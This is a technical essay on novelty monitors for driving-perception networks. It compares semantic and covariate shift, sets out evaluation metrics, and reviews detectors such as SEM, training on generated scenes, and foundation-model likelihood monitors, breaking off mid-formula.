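# Semantic Shift and Covariate Shift in Driving Perception: What a Novelty Monitor Should Flag

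## What a perception monitor does, and the two kinds of shift

A self-driving car relies on neural networks to locate the lane, cars and people in camera images. These networks make mistakes, often with high confidence. A perception monitor runs beside such a network during the drive and flags inputs or outputs that the car should not trust. Much of the research on monitors concerns novelty, meaning input unlike the network's training data. The usual term is out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which does not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Input that comes from that distribution is called in-distribution.

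Suppose a camera network is trained on images taken on clear days in German cities. In one scene, the sun is out and the street is ordinary, but a mattress, which was not among the training classes, lies in the lane. In another, the lane is free and the traffic is ordinary, but it is snowing, and the cars, kerbs and lane markings all look different from those in the training images. The designer of a perception monitor has to decide which of these scenes should raise an alarm.

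A mattress on the road seems like an easy case for a monitor to flag, since the car could hit it. Snow is a harder case because the network may still work well, so that an alarm would stop the car unnecessarily, or it may fail to detect a white van against a white verge. Researchers call the mattress a semantic shift (a new kind of object) and the snow a covariate shift (a change in how familiar objects look), and they disagree about which of these a monitor should catch.

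### From score to flag

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) sorts monitors by where they get their input. Some take only the camera image, before the network processes it. One example is an autoencoder, a second network that learns to compress and rebuild the training images. If it rebuilds a frame badly, that suggests the frame is unfamiliar. Other monitors take the network's internal activations and compare them with the patterns that training images produced. Others check the network's output for low confidence, or for a pedestrian who disappears and reappears between frames. A monitor can also compare the network's labelled picture with the readings of another sensor, such as a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). The choice matters because a monitor that takes only the image has no information about how the network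 will respond to it, and two networks with the same training data can respond differently to the same new input.

Many detectors reduce their evidence to one number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. *How to train your ViT for OOD Detection* (2024) gives the standard rule for image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture: accept an image x if its score S(x) is at least τ, reject it otherwise, and set τ so that 95% of in-distribution images are accepted. A high score here means "familiar". Many other papers use the same method but flip the sign, so that a high score means "novel".

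Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) describe a very simple monitor of this kind in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They attached it to a network that finds runways in images of a landing approach. They computed four properties of every training image (brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy, roughly how varied the pixel values are), fitted a distribution to each, and marked off the extreme tails, for example at 1%. The monitor flags a new image if any one property falls in a tail. The same method would run unchanged on frames from a car's camera. It would probably flag the snow, which changes brightness and edges across the whole frame, but miss a mattress some way down the road, which barely changes any of the four properties.

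Ferreira and colleagues note that most monitoring studies don't cover what happens after the flag. The textbook response is to switch to a simpler controller that doesn't use the faulty perception, but nobody really has one for a car in traffic, because finding the pedestrians requires the neural network. The car can hand over to a human driver, which is dangerous when the situation needs a fast reaction, or make an emergency stop, which is dangerous on a motorway. Milder options are to slow down, run a dehazing filter over a foggy image, or fall back on a spare sensor. The car can also just store the frame, so that people can label it later and retrain the network on it.

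The right threshold depends on which of these responses an alarm triggers, because a false alarm does far more harm in some cases than in others. Saving a few extra frames to disk does almost no harm, but braking hard at 120 km/h is dangerous. A study that reports how often a detector is wrong, but not how the car responds, therefore leaves out about half of what a reader would want to know.

Monitors also differ in what they flag. A monitor for an image classifier usually flags the whole frame. In semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel, the monitor can score each pixel separately, which gives the flag a location that the car could steer around. A monitor can also flag an object, either as a box from an object detector or as a connected patch of flagged pixels. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) counts both pixels and patches, because pixel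 counts let one large nearby object outweigh several small distant ones. In that benchmark's set of road obstacles, the average obstacle covers 0.10% of the image. Most of the detectors discussed in this field were first developed for whole-image classification, where the novel object typically fills the picture, so applying their results to a mattress fifty metres away requires considerable caution.

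### Two axes

Let x be the image and y its correct label (in segmentation, the label of one pixel). The training data follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which is the product of P(x), how often each kind of image appears, and P(y|x), which label is correct for a given image.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(x), differs between training and driving, while the probability of a label given an image, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, snowy images may be rare or absent in training and common in driving, but a car under snow is still a car. In semantic shift, labels appear that had zero probability in training, such as "mattress". A typical network picks from a fixed list of classes, so it may well find the right answer under covariate shift, but it cannot under semantic shift because the right answer is not on the list.

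Semantic shift also changes P(x), because new labels bring new images with them. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications*, define semantic shift as a change in the label distribution that thereby changes the images, and covariate shift as a change in the images alone. A monitor that takes only images therefore gets a change in P(x) either way, which is one reason to doubt that detectors can separate the two. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, instead define semantic shift as a change in P(y|x) while P(x) stays fixed. This definition keeps the algebra simple, but it fits poorly when a new object, such as a mattress in the street, changes the image. It fits better where the labelling rules change, so that the same photograph of a van counts as "car" in one dataset and as a class of its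 own in another.

The sources also use these terms inconsistently. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for new classes and "semantic shift" for known classes in odd states, such as pedestrians in winter coats when the training pictures came from summer, or a truck lying on its side. Dario and colleagues use "semantic" for both. Road-anomaly benchmarks are stricter. Chan and colleagues define an anomaly as an object that fits none of the training classes, which excludes a car in a novel colour. Under that definition, which matches the zero-probability one, the overturned truck is a covariate shift because "truck" is still the right label.

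Wang and colleagues plot semantic shift on the horizontal axis and covariate shift on the vertical axis. The mattress on a sunny German street is far to the right and near the bottom. Ordinary traffic in snow is near the left edge and high up, and a mattress in a snowstorm is far to the right and high up. The axes also show degrees of shift, so drizzle moves a scene up slightly and a blizzard moves it up a lot.

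Tests often include both kinds of shift at once, sometimes by accident. Wang and colleagues point to a common image-classification test in which a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, must detect images from Places, a collection of scenes. Both the classes and the style of picture are new, so a good result does not show which of the two made the images detectable. In driving, *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) deliberately combines unknown objects with varied weather. This is closer to real driving conditions, but when a detector misses an object in fog, it may be unclear whether the object or the fog caused the miss. By contrast, Chan and colleagues collected 85 further images of night scenes and severe weather, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because the shift in appearance was so strong.

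A new country nearly always brings both kinds of shift, because it changes what people drive, build and leave on the road as well as how everything looks. If the German network is used in India, the light, road surface, lane markings, shop signs and car models all change, which is covariate shift. There are also auto-rickshaws, three-wheeled taxis that are missing from the German class list, which is semantic shift. Li and colleagues give the example of kangaroos in Australia, and also mention vehicles with large bullbars, which are known objects with an unfamiliar part. Snow in Germany is mainly covariate shift, because it changes how things look but leaves the kinds of object more or less the same.

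The move brings two complications. First, the mix of known classes also changes (far more motorcycles, for example), which adds no new label but is more than a change in appearance. Second, what counts as a semantic shift depends on the class list. Chan and colleagues remark that the boundaries between cars, vans and rickshaws are fuzzy. The same photograph of a rickshaw is a semantic shift if the known class is "car", because the rickshaw is a new kind of object, but a covariate shift if the class is "vehicle", because the rickshaw is then an odd-looking member of a known class.

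Six datasets recur in work on these questions.

- Cityscapes holds daytime street scenes, mostly from German cities, and its 19 evaluation classes are the usual definition of "known".
- Lost and Found shows small obstacles on German streets, filmed with the same set-up as Cityscapes; its original labels also count children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes contains both.
- ACDC shows driving scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, labelled with the Cityscapes classes, so it mostly isolates covariate shift.
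- The Indian Driving Dataset shows Indian roads and moves both axes.
- RoadAnomaly collects web photographs of unusual things on roads, animals among them.
- SegmentMeIfYouCan is the benchmark by Chan and colleagues, with 100 images in which anomalies can appear anywhere (RoadAnomaly21, an extension of RoadAnomaly) and 327 in which obstacles lie on the road (RoadObstacle21).

### Two scores, one of them ambiguous

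Suppose a monitor ranks ten images, five normal and five novel, from 1 (most familiar) to 10 (most novel). The normal images get ranks 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8, and the one at 8 is there because the sun shone into the lens. The novel images get ranks 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random novel image ranks above a random normal one. Of the 25 pairs of one novel and one normal image, the monitor ranks three wrongly, because the sunny image at 8 outranks the novel images at 5, 6 and 7. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC is useful for comparing methods because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but a car needs one.

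FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does fix a cutoff. But "positive" can mean either group, so the same ranking can give two different values of FPR95. With five images in a group, 95% can only mean all five. If the monitor must accept all five normal images, the cutoff has to sit above rank 8, and the monitor also accepts the novel images at 5, 6 and 7, an error of three in five, or 60%. If it must instead flag all five novel images, the cutoff sits just below rank 5, and the monitor wrongly flags only the sunny image, an error of one in five, or 20%.

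Either of the two rates can be the higher one. If the novel images take ranks 3, 7, 8, 9 and 10 and the normal ones take the rest, the AUROC is again 0.88. The rule that accepts every normal image now lets through only 20% of the novel ones, but the rule that flags every novel image also flags 60% of the normal ones, because the detector ranks one novel image as more familiar than three normal ones. This second detector may be the more worrying one for a car, since that novel image could show a small grey obstacle on grey asphalt.

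Image-level studies mostly report the share of novel images accepted when 95% of normal ones are accepted. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines the measure this way, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) repeats the definition almost word for word. Road-anomaly benchmarks reverse the roles. Chan and colleagues treat anomalies as the positives and report the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold finds 95% of the anomalous pixels. Image classification studies also vary, and *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) lists some that cite one another but switch between the two versions without saying so. Figures from the two versions can't be compared directly.

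Pixel-level error rates can also mislead, because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. In RoadObstacle21, obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels and normal road about 39%, and the rest are excluded from the evaluation. A detector that finds 95% of the obstacle pixels and flags 1% of the normal ones would flag more than three normal pixels for every obstacle pixel it found. Because of this imbalance, *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (2019), an earlier road-anomaly test, ranks methods by average precision, which rewards a detector when the pixels it flags are anomalous. It also reports the false positive rate when 95% of anomalous pixels are detected, because errors at that demanding setting matter for safety.

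### Counting what the monitor is worth

AUROC and FPR95 measure how well a detector separates two groups, but not whether it makes the car safer. Three other measures come closer, and Dario and colleagues use them in a form that requires only counting. Suppose a network gets 20 of 100 frames wrong, and the monitor flags 12 of those along with 13 that the network got right. Safety gain is the share of all frames that the network got wrong and the monitor flagged, or 0.12. Residual hazard is the share that the network got wrong and the monitor missed, or 0.08. Availability cost is the share that the network got right but the monitor flagged, or 0.13. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's error rate, so a monitor can only turn missed errors into caught ones, and doing so reduces availability.

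On 2,212 synthetic landing images, the runway network erred on about 20%. The four-property monitor on its own had a safety gain of 0.041, a residual hazard of 0.161 and an availability cost of 0.150. For every thousand images, it caught only 41 of 202 errors and discarded 150 correct results. The monitor is deliberately crude and the task is from aviation, so these figures are weak evidence about cars. The same three measures apply directly to driving, however, and *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a driving monitor.

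*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) introduced these measures and defined them more broadly, by comparing how safely and how far the vehicle travels with and without the monitor. The paper's driving example shows why that matters. In a simulator, a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, the researchers corrupt the camera image with effects such as smoke, sun flare and noise, and any flag from the monitor stops the car. When they counted frames on which the pedestrian detector erred, the monitor did well over 53 runs, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. When they counted what happened to the car, 15% of the runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, the monitor prevented half of those, and the availability cost rose to 0.80. A stop ended the run, so an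 early false alarm removed every later frame. A real car would presumably set off again, so the 0.80 is harsh, but a false alarm rate that looks low per frame can still seriously disrupt a journey.

The measures also depend on which frames are defined as dangerous, so they cannot settle what a monitor should flag. In the frame counts above, a frame is dangerous when the network gets it wrong. Guerin and colleagues describe another common practice, which labels every image from an unfamiliar condition as a threat and every normal image as safe, regardless of whether the network gets it right. When they scored the same two monitors for an image classifier both ways, the results differed considerably.

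One possible answer comes from the car's specification, which states its operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the conditions, such as road types, places, speeds and weather, in which a driving system is designed to work. Standards bodies word the definition differently, but the ODD is essentially a boundary that the makers write down before the car drives.

There are four views on what the monitor should flag. The first is that it should flag only new kinds of object, which include the mattress but not the snow. The second is that it should flag any departure from the training data, which includes both scenes. The third is that it should flag the network's errors, whatever their cause, so it should flag the snow only in frames that the network gets wrong. The fourth is that it should flag anything outside the operational design domain, the conditions that the makers undertook to handle.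 Snow is outside the domain if the stated conditions exclude it, while a mattress on a dry city street is within it.

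## The view that only new kinds of object should be flagged

On the first view, a monitor should flag a new kind of object, such as a mattress, but not a change in conditions, such as snow. The argument is that engineers train a network on one set of images so that it will work on others, including images of cars in fog. A car in fog is still a car, so if the network misses it, the engineers should train a better network. A monitor that rejects every foggy frame discards the network's correct answers along with its wrong ones, and it discards more correct answers as the network gets better at fog.

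More training on the same classes won't help the system classify a mattress correctly, because none of those classes fits it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes semantic shift as a knowledge gap that somebody needs to identify. On the view that only new kinds of object should be flagged, the monitor's only job is to identify this gap.

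*COOkeD* (2025), which presents a detector for image classifiers, counts known classes with a changed appearance as in-distribution, "since the classifier should be able to classify them". Li and colleagues describe the same division in 3D perception, where changed appearance is a problem for domain generalisation (training a network to work in conditions absent from its training data) and new classes are one for OOD detection. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detectors for image classifiers, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) also appeal to human judgement, arguing that a person sorting pictures of dogs and cars would not put a blurry dog on a pile marked "unknown".

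This argument depends mainly on the class list. Zhang and colleagues also formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the training distribution has almost none. Read literally, this definition covers images of a blizzard whenever the training set contains no snow, but they count such images as in-distribution because the labels are familiar. So the view can't rest on probability alone, and it has the same difficulty as with rickshaws, since a designer who changes the class list also changes what the monitor should flag.

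### Full-spectrum detection

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, turned the view into a test. They objected that researchers either left images with a changed appearance out of their evaluations or counted them as novel, which contradicts the aim of generalising beyond the training data. Their full-spectrum test has four groups of images, which would look something like this for the network trained on clear days in German cities:

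- Training-like images come from the same source as the training data, such as more clear days in German cities.
- Appearance-shifted images show known classes in a new style, such as the same streets in snow.
- Near-novel images show new classes in a familiar style, such as the mattress on a sunny German street.
- Far-novel images differ in both respects, such as a photograph of a coral reef.

A good detector accepts the first two groups and rejects the last two.

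The tests all use image classification. In the simplest, a network learns to recognize handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white images. The appearance-shifted images are digits from two other collections, one of which consists of photographs of house numbers. The near-novel images are letters and items of clothing in a style similar to MNIST's, and the far-novel ones include textures and scenes. A second test uses everyday objects, and a third uses chest X-rays, with images from other hospitals as the appearance-shifted group.

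Yang and colleagues also proposed a detector for the test, called SEM, which is meant to measure how familiar an image's content is after removing the effect of its style. Let x be the features in the network's last layers, x_s the part that reflects content, and x_n the part that reflects style. The ideal score is log p(x_s), the log-probability of the content under the training data. A high score means the content is familiar.

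Nobody knows how to extract x_s cleanly, because the last layers mix content with style. SEM gets round this with an assumption, namely that content and style arise independently:

p(x) = p(x_s) · p(x_n)

Dividing both sides by p(x_n) and taking logarithms gives a score that needs only the two quantities that one can estimate:

SEM(x) = log p(x_s) = log p(x) − log p(x_n)

To estimate p(x), the method compresses the last-layer features of the training images to at most 50 dimensions and fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as bell-shaped clusters, with as many clusters as there are classes. To estimate p(x_n), it computes the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer filter's response over the whole image. These filters respond to simple local patterns, and their statistics reflect an image's style more than the objects in it. The method fits a second mixture, with three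 clusters, to these statistics. It then refines the style estimate with a short round of extra training that uses blends of training images as examples of unfamiliar style.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary sunny street has log p(x) = −10 and log p(x_n) = −4. Subtracting the second from the first gives a SEM score of −6. Under snow, both values drop by 8, to −18 and −12, so the score is still −6. The mattress in the sun also has log p(x) = −18, but its style is ordinary, so log p(x_n) is −4 and the score is −14. A monitor using the last-layer features alone would have rated the snow and the mattress as equally strange.

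The assumption that content and style are independent is doubtful on a road, because the two change together. Snow brings snowploughs and people in heavy coats, and night brings headlights. Style can also be useful evidence, and SEM discards it. With thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images, SEM accepted an average of 90% of far-novel images in the everyday-objects test, while ODIN, an older detector that reacts more to style, accepted 77%.

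### What happens when snow counts as normal

The simplest standard detector uses the network's confidence in its top class, known as the maximum softmax probability. When only ordinary MNIST digits counted as normal, it separated them from near-novel images with an AUROC of 0.96. When Yang and colleagues also counted digits with a changed appearance as normal, the AUROC fell to 0.36, which is worse than guessing. ODIN and a detector based on the network's total output energy scored slightly lower, while SEM reached 0.88.

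In the standard test, without the appearance-shifted digits, the style estimate p(x_n) alone scored 0.998 on near-novel images, higher than every full detector. It measures style rather than content, so a high score on that kind of test is very little evidence that a detector would notice a mattress.

SEM is less convincing than its headline result suggests. On the digit datasets, the last-layer features alone scored 0.873 on near-novel images, and subtracting the style raised that only to 0.885. Subtraction helped more on far-novel images, raising the score from 0.61 to 0.70, but the style estimate alone scored 0.73. On everyday objects, which look much more like a driving camera's images than white digits on black do, SEM scored 0.76 on near-novel images and the best older detector scored 0.73. At the threshold that accepts 95% of normal images, SEM still accepted 87% of the near-novel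 ones, and a monitor with that error rate would miss most mattresses.

Zhang and colleagues ran the full-spectrum test on a larger scale, with a network trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. Their appearance-shifted images were newly collected photographs, artistic renditions of the same classes, and photographs with added corruptions such as noise. Most detectors lost more than ten points of near-novel AUROC. The softmax detector fell from 0.76 to 0.61. MOS, a method that first sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest drop, from 0.73 to 0.66.

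One finding supports the view on practical grounds. The detector SHE achieved the best near-novel result, 0.70, when combined with AugMix, a training method that shows the network randomly distorted mixtures of its training images. Without AugMix, SHE scored 0.61. AugMix is meant to make classifiers robust to changes in appearance, and here it also made the detector better at ignoring those changes.

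Later work has narrowed the gap for some detectors. In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) started from CLIP, a network trained on a very large collection of captioned images, and claim gains of 15.26% and 18.88% over earlier methods on the near-novel parts of two benchmarks. Known images with a changed appearance still overlapped heavily with novel ones until the researchers tuned the text descriptions that CLIP compares with each image. CLIP's training data probably include plenty of drawings and bad photographs, so part of the gain may come from CLIP having already seen images like the "shifted" ones. Progress looks slower among methods that only adjust a trained network's scores. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports full-spectrum results in which ASH, a method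 from the time of the OpenOOD comparison, still comes first.

Another problem is that the full-spectrum test changes the appearance of the normal images without making matching changes to the novel ones, as *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out. On a road, snow changes the appearance of both known objects, such as cars, and novel ones, such as mattresses. The paper's replacement, ImageNet-FS-X, takes known and unknown classes from the same altered image collections, so an image's style no longer indicates whether its class is known or novel.

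### Teaching a driving network to tell the two apart

Gao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Generalize or Detect?*, applied the view to semantic segmentation of street scenes. They first tested how existing training methods handle the two shifts. Training with random changes of colour, blur and contrast, a standard way to make a network robust, improved the network's labelling of known classes in bad weather but made it worse at finding unknown objects. Methods that train a network to find unknown objects produced high uncertainty on known objects that merely looked different, such as a car in an unusual colour or a pedestrian in unfamiliar clothes.

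Their explanation is that the usual training data never show both shifts together in a realistic way. A common recipe cuts an object out of one photograph and pastes it into a street scene, which adds a new object but leaves the weather alone. Gao and colleagues paste the object into the label map, the picture in which each pixel holds a class name, and then have an image generator paint a new photograph to match the whole map:

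1. They take a label map from Cityscapes and paste in the outline of an object that is not a Cityscapes class.
2. They write a text prompt that names one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, day or night, and the new object, which the prompt places on the road by accident.
3. ControlNet, an add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion, paints the scene. The street keeps its layout, but the cars, the light and the weather all change, and the new object gets the same lighting as everything else.
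4. A filter discards the failures. One segmentation network checks whether an object of roughly the right shape is there, and another checks that it doesn't look like a known class.

This gives three kinds of pixel: known classes in the original photographs, known classes in the repainted ones, and new objects. The network learns an uncertainty score u for every pixel from a loss with three parts. For one known pixel, its repainted counterpart and one new-object pixel, with the margins that the team used for one of its two networks, the loss is

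max(10 − (u_new − u_known), 0) + max(5 − (u_new − u_repainted), 0) + max(5 + u_repainted − u_known, 0)

The first two parts push the new object's uncertainty above that of known classes, whether original or repainted. The third pushes the repainted pixel's uncertainty down towards, and even below, that of the original. Suppose the uncertainty scores are 8 for a mattress pixel, 0 for a car in the sun and 6 for the same car repainted in fog. The three parts are then 2, 3 and 11, and most of the total comes from the foggy car's high score. If that score drops to 1, the total falls from 16 to 8.

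Training has two stages. The first updates only the layer that computes u. The second also adjusts the features and trains the network to label known classes in the repainted scenes, ignoring the pixels with the largest errors because the generator probably got those wrong. The second stage matters for the view because it also teaches the network to recognise the car in fog.

The team trained on Cityscapes and tested on five sets. RoadAnomaly and the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets contain real photographs. ACDC-POC has 200 ACDC images with unknown objects added by an image generator. The team also used 240 synthetic scenes from MUAD. The table compares the method with RPL, an earlier detector trained with pasted objects. Both use the same segmentation network. The error rate is the share of normal pixels flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of anomalous pixels.

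| Test set | Average precision, RPL | Average precision, trained on both shifts | Error rate, RPL | Error rate, trained on both shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly | 71.6% | 74.6% | 17.7% | 16.1% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 83.5% | 88.1% | 11.7% | 8.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 85.9% | 90.7% | 0.58% | 0.26% |
| ACDC-POC | 77.8% | 82.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| MUAD | 27.7% | 36.1% | 24.5% | 18.7% |

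The method also improved labelling of known classes. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU), the overlap between predicted and true regions averaged over the classes, was 54.1% on ACDC-POC, against 46.4% for RPL and 46.9% for a network with standard training. So the two goals are compatible, at least to a degree. On a newer segmentation network, the method reached 90.2% average precision on RoadAnomaly. Comparisons on that set suggest why the combined images help. Average precision was 83.7% when the training images had new objects but no change of scene, and 89.1% when the weather and the object were added in separate steps.

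According to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios*, RoadAnomaly and SegmentMeIfYouCan mostly contain clear-weather scenes. ACDC-POC and MUAD include bad weather, but their unknown objects are artificial. The results therefore include few tests of real unknown objects in bad conditions, although the case that matters most to a driver is a real object in the dark. The MUAD figures are also poor in absolute terms, since a monitor that flags 19% of normal pixels would be useless in a car.

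The figures date from 2024, but newer methods have not clearly improved on them. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) builds on the same earlier detector as the stronger version by Gao and colleagues. On RoadAnomaly, it flags 12.9% of normal pixels when it finds 95% of the anomalous ones, compared with 7.5% for the older method. *ClimaOoD* (2025) uses generated data on a larger scale, with 10,230 synthetic training images covering six weather conditions and 93 categories of unknown object.

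Other recent work gives reason to doubt that every new class needs an alarm. *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows a leading detector flagging distant buildings and roadside vegetation, which do not matter to a car that stays on the road. A sofa in a front garden really is a new kind of object, but it is harmless too. The view therefore needs at least a condition on the object's location.

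The claim that a network can't label a new class also depends on the class list being fixed. Open-vocabulary networks match image regions to words, so a user can add the word "mattress" without retraining. But someone has to think of the word, which is hard for objects that nobody expected. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) tests open-vocabulary networks on unseen classes in unseen conditions. Its benchmark has only a moderate number of classes so far, and the paper names categories critical to driving safety as a priority for expansion.

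### When the network fails in the dark

The main objection to the claim that a classifier should be able to handle a changed appearance is that it often can't. When it can't, a car in fog is effectively unfamiliar to the network, but the monitor raises no alarm because fog is not a new class.

The full-spectrum tests contain evidence for this. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the ImageNet classifier was right on 76% of the normal images in the standard test, but on only 54% once the appearance-shifted images were added. The full-spectrum test therefore rewards a detector for accepting a set of images of which the classifier gets nearly half wrong. Networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so some of the "false alarms" on shifted images that lowered the softmax detector's score were probably correct warnings.

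Night driving gives the objection its strongest support. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) reports an mIoU of 11% and 19% on two sets of night scenes for a network trained on Cityscapes. Training on both shifts helps, but not enough. Gao and colleagues reached 35% on the night images of ACDC-POC, compared with 69% in fog. A low average can come partly from fences and walls, which matter less than people, but the overlap across all four weather conditions was still only 63% for pedestrians and 32% for riders.

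The third part of the training loss makes this worse because it lowers the uncertainty of repainted pixels from known classes, whether or not the network labels them correctly. If the network mistakes a cyclist at night for part of the road, a monitor that meets its training goal perfectly would still report low uncertainty there, because "cyclist" is a known class.

Defenders of the view can answer that this is a job for other parts of the system, such as more robust training. *Domain Generalization for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a survey, finds that foundation models, large networks pre-trained on broad data, have brought significant gains, though it describes research on them as still at an initial stage. How far this answer holds depends on the driving conditions. In a 2024 comparison by Gao and colleagues, the strongest method had an mIoU of 78% in fog and 34% at night on the original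 ACDC images. Expecting the network to learn to cope therefore looks reasonable for fog, but on these figures it had not yet done so for night driving.

In the night-scene experiment, a second network trained on ACDC's adverse conditions raised the mIoU on the two night sets to 51% and 56%. To use it, the system first had to detect that it was dark, which a router did for every image before passing it to the second network. The remedy therefore depended on detecting a covariate shift. The system switched networks rather than rejecting the frame, which fits the spirit of the view, but it could not have done so if it ignored changes in appearance. The remedy also relied on engineers having foreseen darkness and collected images of it.

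The other answer is to add a separate confidence measure, so that one component flags new classes and another flags likely mistakes on known ones. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) offers some support. It trains a network so that its uncertainty about each pixel tracks its errors when the appearance of images changes, and reports better results than methods without such training across 23 unfamiliar datasets. The evidence for street scenes is indirect, because the network outlines objects without naming them and the datasets range from art to cell nuclei.

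Splitting the work is useful because the two alarms call for different responses. The car can steer around a mattress, but in darkness it should slow down or change networks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) similarly argues for reporting the type of shift because risks and remedies differ. But with a second component, the car does raise an alarm in the foggy frames that the network gets wrong, so the view is right only about what one component should do. If a designer applies it to the whole monitor and leaves out the second component, the car will warn about mattresses but not when it can't make out a cyclist at night.

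## The view that any departure from the training data should be flagged

A monitor that flags any departure from the training data would raise an alarm for the mattress, the snow and the dark street alike. The argument for such a monitor is that a test estimates a network's accuracy only on the distribution the test images come from. Suppose engineers try the network on a thousand German images that it has not seen before, and it labels 95% of the pixels correctly. They can expect similar accuracy on more images from similar streets in similar weather, but they can't infer from this result whether the network will do just as well in snow or fail badly.

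Nobody can list in advance every condition that needs testing, even after adding snow, fog, night and India. Even switching to a second network at night required engineers to foresee darkness. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) argue that many detectors have the same problem. These detectors need examples of the expected shifts during training, which gives little reason to trust them on a shift that nobody expected. They propose modelling the training data, which engineers do have, and flagging whatever is improbable under that model.

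Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, conclude that once the input leaves the training domain, the network's output no longer counts as reliable. Their argument shows only that nobody knows whether the output is reliable. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* goes further and claims that distribution shifts "will significantly degrade model accuracy". This is too strong as a general rule, since the best network in the 2024 comparison by Gao and colleagues performed fairly well in fog. But the view doesn't depend on that claim. It is a rule about the burden of proof, under which the car should not rely on the network in any condition until someone has tested it there.

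### Rebuilding the image

The 2023 experiment by Sämann and Gross is a simple early version of the idea. They froze a trained segmentation network and added a second output branch that rebuilds the input image from the network's internal features. The branch works like the autoencoder monitors and learns only from images in one set of conditions. They measured the quality of the rebuilt image in decibels, as 10 · log₁₀(1/MSE), where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an MSE of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and 0.05 gives 13.

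The training images were 2,392 computer-generated street scenes at dawn. For the test, Sämann and Gross used 1,775 dawn images from other sequences and 13,921 images in other conditions, including fog, rain, night and winter as well as spring and summer. Most dawn images scored between 18 and 22 decibels and most of the others between 13 and 20, so no threshold could separate single images cleanly. Averaging the score over 50 consecutive images separated the two groups completely.

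Fifty images took ten seconds at the dataset's rate of five per second, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 140 metres in that time. This delay is tolerable for detecting fog, which usually lasts for minutes, but too long for detecting a mattress, because the car reaches it before the average has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* therefore treats tracking aggregate changes over time as a separate task.

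Sämann and Gross also checked whether the score predicted how well the network labelled the scene. Labelling was much worse outside the dawn conditions, so the alarm was justified on average. But the score did not reliably predict how accurately a given image was labelled. Dawn images that the branch rebuilt better had very slightly better labels, while in the other images better rebuilding went with worse labels. Night scenes may be part of the reason, since a nearly black picture is easy to rebuild and hard to label, though Sämann and Gross don't break the result down by condition.

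### From features to a likelihood

Keser and colleagues looked for a better description of the training images. They tried autoencoders trained only on Cityscapes, with poor results. When the threshold accepted 95% of normal images, the best autoencoder version still accepted 56% of the images with obstacles from Lost and Found. Their explanation is that a network trained on one limited dataset doesn't learn rich enough features. They therefore took features from foundation models, which have much broader training data, and compared 19 versions of four such models. The monitor works in three steps:

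1. It runs every Cityscapes training image through the pretrained model and keeps the features. In the best version, the model is the image-processing part of Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a text description. It reduces each image to 768 numbers.
2. It fits a probability density to these features, which is high where training images are common and low where they are rare.
3. For each new image, it computes the logarithm of the density at that image's features, the log-likelihood, and flags the image if the value falls below a threshold.

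The runway monitor that checks brightness and edges applies the same idea to four numbers in place of 768.

None of these steps uses the driving network. Keser and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a carmaker may have bought the network from a supplier that doesn't give access to its internals. The drawback, as with any monitor that takes only the image as input, is that the alarm doesn't depend on how well the network performs.

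The simpler of the two main densities is a Gaussian mixture, which SEM also uses. With K clusters, the density for a feature vector f is

p(f) = π₁ N(f | μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_K N(f | μ_K, Σ_K)

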